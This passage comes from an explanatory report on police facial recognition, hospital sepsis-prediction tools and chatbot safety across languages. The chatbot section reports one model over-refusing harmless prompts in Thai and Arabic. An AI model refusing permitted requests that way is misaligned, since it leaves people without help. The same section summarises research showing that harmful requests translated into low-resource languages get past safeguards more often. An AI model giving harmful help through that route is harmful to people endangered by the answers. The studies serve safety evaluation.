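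Even if the false-alert rate were the same for everyone, people who pass the cameras more often would face more false alerts, so the choice of location matters as well as the threshold. Police scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024, but these totals don't show who was scanned most. Police guidelines limit cameras to "permitted locations", but Thompson's lawyer argued that these include most public spaces in London.

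The best-documented location is Croydon, in south London, where the Metropolitan Police tried fixed cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the cameras with 173 arrests and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before. Wilding looked at smaller areas and found that crime had risen in one of the places beside the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards. Without comparable areas that had no cameras, the figures can't show whether the cameras reduced crime, moved it or had little effect. They also don't show whether the cameras scanned a representative mix of Londoners.

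The evidence of unequal selection is clearer for scans that officers make with a phone. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that the force scanned 271 people in 2025. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of them, compared with 11% of people arrested in the area and about 7% of its population. Officers chose whom to scan, so an unbiased algorithm would not remove this difference.

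### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia to replace Cognitec's. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says that the National Physical Laboratory found settings at which the new algorithm was highly accurate, with no significant variation between groups. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it operationally in early 2026. By November 2026 the Home Office was promising to make the algorithm, which it described as "without bias", available to forces from 2027.

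That description goes further than the test result, which applies only to certain settings. Police can change the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy", according to the Home Office's summary. If forces again find they are getting too few leads, they could lower the threshold on the new algorithm as they did on the old one. Whether that would bring back a large disparity depends on how the algorithm performs at lower settings.

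The government also plans to legislate. After a consultation from December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced specific powers and duties for police and a new independent oversight body. The government says police technologies will need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and that the new body will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

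William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked who will decide whether a use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and how national technical standards will emerge (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). A standard that required testing but left the threshold to police would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because police chiefs already had the test results when they made it. As of 17 November 2026, the government had not introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament.

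## Hospital prediction tools: who can afford to check them

Most American hospitals use software that predicts which patients are likely to become seriously ill. The same software can work well in one hospital and poorly in another, and its accuracy can change as patients and treatments change. Each hospital therefore has to check how well the software works on its own patients, whereas Waymo could send one school-bus update to its whole fleet. Hospitals that belong to larger groups run these checks much more often than independent ones.

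### Why the same tool performs differently

A prediction tool combines information from a patient's electronic record, such as blood tests and medication, into a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, the tool alerts a nurse or doctor. A common use is to warn of sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives.

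According to *Transforming sepsis management*, a sepsis model that does well in research can perform worse elsewhere because hospitals differ in their patients, treatment practices and data quality. For example, a tool that uses a blood count will be unreliable until the laboratory returns one, which takes longer in some hospitals than in others.

Even if everything else is equal, a tool raises more false alarms for each correct warning at hospitals where the disease is rarer. Suppose a tool catches 60% of sepsis cases and raises false alarms for 10% of other patients. At a hospital where 60 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, staff get 36 correct warnings and 94 false alarms, or fewer than three for each correct warning. At a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 do, staff get 12 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, or about eight for each correct warning. Nurses at the second hospital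 have more reason to start ignoring the alerts.

Accuracy also varies over time. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has or develops the condition than to one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 during that period.

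A tool in use can also distort the data that researchers need to judge it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organ function had worsened. An alert may prompt staff to order the culture and antibiotics, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. If a patient had sepsis but nobody treated it, the case doesn't count as missed.

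### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, a team led by Wong tested it independently and found an AUROC of 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as far below the advertised performance. One weakness was that the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

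*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports earlier results for admitted patients at the standard alert settings. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. If 60 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the model would have caught 20 of them, missed 40 and raised about 145 false alarms.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past patients' records. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86 at three test sites. Wong and colleagues then tested the model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. This time the results were consistent with Epic's figures, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

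To compare the four systems, the team set the model's threshold in each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The table converts their results into patients per 1,000 visits or stays.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 41 | 25 | 16 | about 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 64 | 38 | 26 | about 110 |
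| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 14 | about 60 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 18 | 11 | 7 | about 40 |

Michigan would get about four times as many false alarms per 1,000 patients as MetroHealth from the same product. The difference in thresholds may matter more. If Michigan copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would miss more than 40% of its cases, and probably many more, because it needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60%. A hospital that never checks its threshold could make this mistake without noticing.

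The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the team ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases and 54% of Emory's.

Among the four systems, the model did best at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital that treats many patients who can't pay, and worst at the two university hospitals that take the most complex cases. This ranking doesn't fit the idea that poorer hospitals always get worse AI. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins outside the hospital than sepsis that develops during a long stay. They found no major differences in its performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with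 each group's sepsis rate. But all four systems are large and had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how well the model works in a small hospital that installs it without adjustment.

The number of false alarms also depends on how researchers count. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and in the table a stay counts as a success if any score passed the threshold before sepsis began, even days earlier. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares two ways of counting at another site. The revised model had an AUROC of 0.86 when judged by whole stays, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Its AUROC fell to 0.62 when each score was judged separately, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one. Hospitals can reduce the burden by silencing repeat alerts for several hours, but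 this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Even so, the revised model is clearly better than the original. At 60% sensitivity, the original raised between 6 and 13 false alarms for each correct warning across the four systems, and the revised one raised between 3 and 7. Yet Epic reported in August 2025, three years after the revised model came out, that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original, which leaves their patients with the worse tool. The revised model was in use at 95 organisations, which run 731 hospitals.

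### Which hospitals test their tools

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues published the best-known figures in *Health Affairs* in 2025, using a 2023 survey with usable answers from 2,425 hospitals. Of these, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from their electronic records supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. Testing was more common in hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system.

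The 44% figure makes bias testing look rarer than it was. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the same survey and its 2024 successor in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2023, 63% of hospitals using predictive models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, and 44% had done so for bias. Nong and colleagues reported nearly the same shares, so they probably didn't count hospitals that had tested only some models. With those hospitals included, 80% had tested at least some models for accuracy and 73% for bias. By 2024, the shares testing all or most of their models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias.

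The table gives the 2024 results by type of hospital. Critical access hospitals are small and remote, with fewer than 25 beds. The three middle columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI and show how many check all or most of their models. The last column combines the figures for use and accuracy testing to estimate the share of all hospitals that use predictive AI but haven't tested most of their models for accuracy.

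| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Test for accuracy | Test for bias | Monitor after installation | Use it mostly untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% | 22% |
| In a health system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% | 21% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% | 21% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% | 21% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% | 22% |
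| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% | 20% |

Independent hospitals are much less likely than hospitals in health systems to use predictive AI, and those that use it are much less likely to test it. These differences offset each other, so about a fifth of hospitals of every type use mostly untested tools. The gap is larger for tested tools, which about 65% of hospitals in health systems have, compared with only 15% of independent ones. If the tools work, patients of independent hospitals lose more from going without them than from getting untested ones.

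The difference in testing is also growing. From 2023 to 2024, the share of users testing most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in health systems but fell from 44% to 41% in independent hospitals.

All these answers are self-reported, and only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. A thorough study and a quick look at a vendor's dashboard could both count as an evaluation. Fifteen percent of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had tested them for bias. The survey also accepted tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if its parent group had tested the tool on pooled data, mostly from larger hospitals. A good pooled result could hide poor performance at the small hospital. Wong and colleagues cite a 2023 study of nine networked hospitals in which the first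 Epic model's performance varied between hospitals.

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report a newer survey, in which 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025. After adjustment for other characteristics, hospitals were 24 percentage points more likely to use it if they belonged to a health system, 21 points more likely if they had Epic's records system, and 13 points more likely if they had a high operating margin. Critical access hospitals were 8 points less likely to use it, and hospitals in very deprived areas were 6 points less likely. Being urban or rural made almost no difference by itself. Rural hospitals seem to lag because they are more often small, independent and short of money. Richwine and colleagues did not study testing, so the 2024 figures remain the best guide to that.

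### What a local test takes

To test a sepsis tool, a hospital has to save the tool's scores, determine which patients had sepsis, and count the misses and false alarms at several thresholds. Having doctors read the records is the best way to identify sepsis, but it is slow. The hospital should repeat the test when the vendor updates the tool or when its own patients or treatments change. Most of the cost is the time of analysts and clinicians, whom a small hospital may not employ or be able to spare.

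*Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review, found that rural projects report too little computing infrastructure, staff, money and data. When researchers tested a rural tool, they usually used a random part of the original data that they had held back while building it. That method can give overly optimistic results, partly because the test patients come from the same place and period as the patients used to build the tool. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, quotes Nong's warning that hospitals with few resources buy "off the shelf" tools that may have been designed for very different patients.

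More money would not solve the shortage of data. If a hospital treats $n$ sepsis patients and its tool catches a share $p$ of them, the margin of error on that share is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a small hospital treats 30 sepsis patients a year and its tool catches 18 of them, or 60%. The margin of error is 18 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could be from about 42% to 78%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 cases, or 12 years of data, by which time the tool and the patients would have changed. Testing for bias is even harder. If a tenth of the patients belong to a minority group, the hospital has only three cases a year to judge how well the tool works for them. By comparison, the University of Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in the four months that Wong and colleagues studied.

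### Shared testing and government rules

Small hospitals therefore need to pool their data with similar hospitals or borrow results from them. The review of rural research recommends exploring partnerships in which university hospitals and rural communities share data and resources. The Health AI Partnership, which Richwine and colleagues cite, runs a network to help hospitals put AI into practice. With its advice, a hospital can avoid designing a test from scratch, but someone still has to collect the local data.

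The US government has reduced what software suppliers must disclose about predictive tools. From January 2025, certified records software that included a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, including its intended patients, training data, known risks and test results. Suppliers also had to manage the tool's risks. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) abolished both requirements from late December. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the changes as reducing burdens on developers. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, which also drops 14 certification criteria.

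ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions during care, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) argues in response that the descriptions were mainly useful to the people who buy and oversee the tools, and that many of the tools fall outside FDA medical device review. Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, but while a large health system has the lawyers and purchasing power to insist on them, a 20-bed hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. The descriptions gave buyers some idea of whether developers had tested a tool on similar patients, though they never showed how well it worked in a particular hospital.

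The European Union's AI Act places more duties on suppliers. For high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, it will require suppliers to monitor performance after sale and users to watch how the system operates. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026.

A central body can do checks that a small hospital can't. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to records described by Nonalgorithmic, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the first three months, over late decisions, apparently wrong denials and other problems. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them. A regulator could collect similar records on sepsis alerts from hundreds of small hospitals,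 although those alerts are warnings rather than insurance decisions.

Zionts and Tahir (2026) report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that a $50 billion federal programme is set to spread AI health tools across rural America, despite little evidence on whether they improve care there. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the programme could also help rural hospitals build the capacity to use AI. Whether it narrows the difference in testing will depend on how much of the money pays for analysts and shared data.

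### Can an untested tool still help?

A hospital with few specialists might benefit more from an imperfect tool than a large hospital would, because its staff see sepsis less often and may recognise it later. The evidence partly supports this. In the four health systems, the revised Epic model typically gave its correct warnings 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis. It also performed best where more of the sepsis began outside the hospital, which is probably the kind small hospitals see most.

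There is also trial evidence, though not from small hospitals. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Tarabichi and others tested an early-warning system that alerted both clinicians and pharmacists in an emergency department, and patients got antibiotics sooner. The pharmacists may have contributed to this, and many small hospitals don't have one on duty at night. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the revised Epic model saves lives.

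An untested tool can also do harm. At Michigan's rates, staff would have to check nearly 190 patients in every 1,000 to find 25 with sepsis. Two nurses on a night shift would have to take the time for these checks from other patients. Staff who trust the tool may be slower to suspect sepsis in a patient who triggers no alert.

A small hospital can guard against the worst failures without a full study by keeping a list of its sepsis patients and noting which ones triggered an alert in time. Thirty cases a year are too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 60% from one of 50%, but enough to reveal a badly chosen threshold. If a tool really caught 60% of cases, the chance that it would catch nine or fewer out of 30 is about one in 1,000.

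## Chatbot safeguards across languages

The safeguards for someone who writes to a chatbot in Hausa or Javanese depend on which languages its developer chose for safety training and testing, and developers usually focus on English. Many studies have found weaker safeguards in other languages, especially those with little text online. But the gap varies widely between models, and a large 2026 study found that more than a third of the chatbot set-ups it tested were least safe in English.

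### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, much of it from the web. The model learns many languages this way, along with plenty of harmful material. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. Next, people or other AI systems compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Some products also screen messages with separate filters.

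*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) points out that models learn languages mostly in the first stage of training, while the later stages, which teach safety, rely mostly on English. A model can therefore know enough Swahili to answer a question but have seen few or no refusals in Swahili. Speakers of many languages also lack safety tests in their own language and research institutions that could write them. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, yet researchers usually class it as low-resource because little digital text is available for training and testing AI.

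Safety training in English helps less in other languages than it does in English. *LSR* (2026), which introduces a test for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that training on human preferences cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and only 20% in low-resource ones.

### Looking for refusal inside the model

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the reason in the models' internal calculations. A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, one list per layer. The team averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result, $r_{\text{en}}$, is a direction that earlier research had linked to refusing. They did the same for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and calculated how much of the English direction each language retained:

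$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{L}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

A value of 100% means that harmful prompts in language $L$ push the model as far towards refusal as harmful English prompts do. Zero means they don't push it towards refusal, and a negative value means they push it away from refusal.

The published table covers three models and four languages. The retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. For Hausa, the share was 1% in Qwen and slightly below zero in Mistral and Llama.

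These models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and models of this size generally get no safety training in African languages. The study therefore shows what happens when developers rely on English safety training to carry over to those languages. Oppong and colleagues cite earlier work that found a shared refusal direction across languages in which models had received safety training, so the problem may shrink if developers also train models for safety in African languages.

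Poor comprehension also affects the results. Qwen often produced corrupted Amharic script, and a model that can't understand a prompt has little basis for refusing it. But poor comprehension doesn't explain all the results, since Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

### How few languages researchers study

For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts mentioned "safe" or "safety", and kept the roughly 210 that were relevant. English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Languages such as Swahili and Telugu appeared mainly in studies of many languages, which rarely examine any of them in detail. About half of the English-only papers did not specify which language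 they studied.

The papers all came from one family of conferences, which Yong and colleagues chose because it covers more languages than other major venues, so the imbalance may well be larger elsewhere. They also looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

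Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Safety training outside English is rare and limited to a handful of high-resource languages, according to the same brief. Tests for weapons and hacking risks, the brief's main subject, are even more concentrated in English.

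Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety tests and found that only seven focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten tests of general language ability they reviewed. Some native speakers are evidently willing to write test questions, but safety researchers have made less use of them.

Even when a test covers many languages, its average can hide a low score in one of them. Yong and colleagues reanalysed harmlessness scores for four early chatbots in up to ten languages. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6 out of 100, but scored only 62.6 in Bengali. Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.2, scored 78.1 in Bengali, and never fell below 70. A buyer who went by the average would have picked the worse model for Bengali speakers.

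### What governments' joint test found

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most careful comparisons of chatbot safeguards across languages. It was run by safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to manipulate the model into nine languages. Some languages got only part of the set, but the translations still produced more than 6,000 new prompts. They tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

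On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, including in Japanese and Mandarin, but every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The models were weakest at resisting manipulation. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the prompts that tested this. On privacy, results in English were worse than in some other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

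The reviewers' notes on Farsi show how a weaker answer can affect an ordinary user. For a prompt about how to respond to a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, the English answer advised the user to avoid the neighbour and report the matter, while the Farsi answer recommended talking to the neighbour directly. On a question about denying girls an education, the English answer strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer disagreed only mildly. The guidelines counted the mild answer as acceptable, so an acceptability rate does not capture this difference.

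It was uncommon for an answer to be acceptable in English but not in Farsi or Cantonese. The reviewer found 21 such cases in 496 Farsi comparisons. In the Cantonese mismatches, the English answer was the unacceptable one about as often as the Cantonese answer.

The institutes also had an AI model judge the same answers, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. The most common reason was that the AI judge accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. These disagreements are as large as the gaps between languages, so a test that relies only on an AI judge could show a false gap or hide a real one. The human judgments are also limited, because most languages had few reviewers and the results came from a single run.

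### LinguaSafe and a small recent test

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 45,000 items in 12 languages. Some items came from native speakers' online writing, and others were English items that the team translated or adapted to local culture. The table gives vulnerability scores for five of the models. The score combines results on multiple-choice questions about recognising harm with the rate of unsafe answers, and lower is better.

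| Model | English | Thai | Hungarian | Bengali | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 18.6 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 19.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 5.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26.6 | 31.9 | 31.6 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 38.7 | 34.3 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6 | 20.6 | 26.7 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Eight of the nine models did worse in Bengali than in English, and six did worse in Malay. Those are the two languages the team classes as low-resource. But English was the best language for only four models, and GPT-4o and Claude both did worst in Hungarian, which has more online text than Bengali or Malay. The amount of online text in a language is therefore a poor guide to how safe a particular model will be in it.

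In a smaller experiment, Gaikwad put 75 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B in six languages. None of the English answers was unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 800 tries. However, software did both the translation and the judging, so the experiment is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

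### Models that seem safe because they don't understand

A nonsensical reply to a dangerous request doesn't help anyone do harm, and many tests count it as safe. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 harmful Hausa prompts and recorded a 100% refusal rate. But 96% of the refusals had low linguistic quality, and the model often failed to engage with the prompt. On harmless questions, it scored only 26% for helpfulness.

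In experiments by Oppong and colleagues with Qwen and similar models, the average probability of a standard refusal to a harmful Hausa prompt was below 4%. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Lemofouet's team, which counted any reply that an AI judge considered safe. Oppong's team looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a garbled answer would count as safe in Lemofouet's study but not as a refusal in Oppong's.

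*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a similar problem in Yoruba, where poor comprehension did more than safety rules to stop the six models it covers from giving harmful answers. In Nigerian Pidgin, prompts involving cultural stereotypes were the most likely to get harmful answers.

When chatbots fail to understand prompts in low-resource languages, those languages look safer than they are, so correcting for this would widen the measured gap. Most of these tests use requests for help with wrongdoing, where a bad answer can endanger people who never use the chatbot and may not speak the language. Poor comprehension also affects users with ordinary questions, such as a Hausa speaker who may get a useless answer.

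### Chatbots that are least safe in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, provide the best evidence that safeguards don't always get weaker outside English. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 English prompts from MultiJail, an existing test, and on translations of those prompts into nine languages. They ran most models at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and repeated every prompt ten times, which produced about 1.9 million answers. An AI judge scored the answers, and two people who checked a sample of 300 agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdict 93% and 97% of the time.

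English had the highest rate of unsafe answers of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 model configurations. If language made no difference, this would happen in about six. Several of the 22 were the same model at different settings, so they were not independent, but the proportion was almost the same with one setting per model (6 of 16). On a second set of prompts, English had the highest rate in 22 of 53 configurations. The other 39 configurations in the main test were least safe in another language, often Swahili or Javanese for OpenAI's models.

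The reversal varied by company, appearing in all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's five. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts, 15.4% of Javanese, 14.7% of Swahili and 12.3% of Bengali. Even its Bengali rate was higher than the overall rate of any OpenAI or Anthropic configuration, none of which exceeded 6.6%. A Bengali speaker would therefore benefit more from a chatbot that is safer overall than from one that gives fewer unsafe answers in Bengali than in English.

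Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in other languages only because it didn't understand them. A second AI model found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of the answers. Removing those answers raised the rate of unsafe answers to 16.1% in Javanese and 22.3% in English, so most of the gap remained. Incomprehension may explain a small model's perfect score in Hausa, but not Grok's results.

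### Separating the language from the prompt

A raw failure rate mixes several causes. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the models are the pupils and the harmful prompts are the questions. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

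$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The terms in the first inner bracket describe the model, and those in the second describe the difficulty of responding safely:

- $\theta_j$ is the model's overall robustness, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for how well that model does in language $L$.
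- $\beta_i$ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is whatever difficulty remains for that one prompt in that one language.
- $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose a model has a robustness of 1, a prompt has a difficulty of −2, and $\alpha$ is 1. In English the other terms are zero, so the difference is 3 and the model responds safely 95% of the time. In Swahili, suppose the model's robustness is 0.3 lower and the language adds 0.2 to the difficulty. The difference falls to 2.5 and the probability of a safe response to 92%. If this prompt also has a gap of 2 in Swahili, the difference falls to 0.5 and the probability to 62%.

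The data alone don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the language and how much from individual prompts. If every Swahili prompt were harder by the same amount, the difference could be counted as either a language effect or a set of prompt effects. To separate the two, the team picked 40 prompts that behaved much the same in every language and assumed that their individual gaps were close to zero. For the other prompts, the method also pulls the gap, $\tau$, towards zero unless the answers are strong evidence against this. The team chose the 40 by a rule of thumb, which in simulations sometimes included prompts that did have a gap, so the individual values are estimates.

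Under these assumptions, 44% of the remaining prompts were harder in Javanese than the language's general effect would predict. The figure was 34% for Swahili and 17–27% for the other seven languages. Low-resource languages therefore have more of these unexpectedly hard prompts, even though some models are safer in them overall.

The team also used the AUROC, as in the sepsis studies, to measure how well different information predicted whether a held-out answer was safe. Knowing only the language gave 0.53, hardly better than chance. Knowing only the model gave 0.70, and the full formula gave 0.94. For these commercial chatbots, the choice of model and the exact request matter far more than the language alone.

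### How a bad translation creates a false gap

Some of the largest gaps came from translation errors in the test. One English prompt asked how to hot-wire a car, but the Bengali version asked how to warm one up. This prompt produced the largest gaps in the study, and only 43% of the Bengali answers to it counted as safe. In another prompt, a question about selling drugs became one about selling medicine. A model that answers a harmless-sounding question may be behaving sensibly, but the test can still record a failure to refuse.

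Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of properly translated prompts in every language. If translators get a tenth of the prompts wrong in one language, and the judge marks half of the answers to those as unsafe, the measured rate is

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 9.5\%$$

The model would appear almost twice as dangerous in that language, even though its safeguards are the same. An error can also hide a gap. The Chinese version of a prompt about drugging someone's drink asked only about secretly drinking it, and 91% of the answers counted as safe.

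Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 of the translations for Zhang and colleagues. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, which together make up 11% of those checked. The average gap was 0.58 for the poor translations and 0.13 for the good ones. But translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the gaps across all prompts, so bad translation explains some of the most extreme results but not the general pattern.

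Tests that use unedited machine translations probably contain more errors than tests that use edited ones. Ning and colleagues checked 500 items each in Bengali and Malay. They found mistakes in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay items that a language model had translated in one step. After the model assessed and revised its translations and human reviewers corrected them, the error rates fell to 12% and 3%.

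### Which differences remain

Newer models seem to have smaller gaps. According to Mustafa and Wu, when researchers first used the MultiJail prompts, models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested newer models with the same prompts, English had the highest overall rate of harmful answers, largely because of Grok. Gaikwad likewise compares the 9.3% rate in Llama with 79% for GPT-4 in a 2023 study. The models, attack methods and judges all changed between these studies, so they don't measure progress precisely. Zhang's team tested mainly the companies' smaller and cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, so results for the strongest models may differ. Anthropic's pooled rate doesn't show how those results vary by language.

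In Zhang's study, the largest prompt-specific gaps between languages mostly involved concrete acts such as theft, while the gaps for discrimination and self-harm were smaller. The team suggests that models may connect physical concepts across languages less well than abstract ones. Still, a model that refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others, so improving its general robustness should help in every category.

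Evidence on how much local context matters is mixed. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 prompts with large gaps between languages despite perfect translations involved ideas that don't transfer well, such as US Social Security numbers. But when Oppong's team rewrote harmful prompts to suit local life, the average probability of a refusal barely changed, from 1.05% to 1.15%, though it was already so low that it could not have fallen much.

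Some apparent safety comes from refusing too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had excellent safety scores in Thai and Arabic, but it also refused harmless prompts in those languages at a high rate. The MultiJail benchmark can reward such refusals because some of its prompts appear harmless. An AI model rated 45 of the 315 prompts as mostly or entirely harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A chatbot that refuses to answer that question is scored as safe, even though its refusal leaves the person less protected.

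### Training in the language itself

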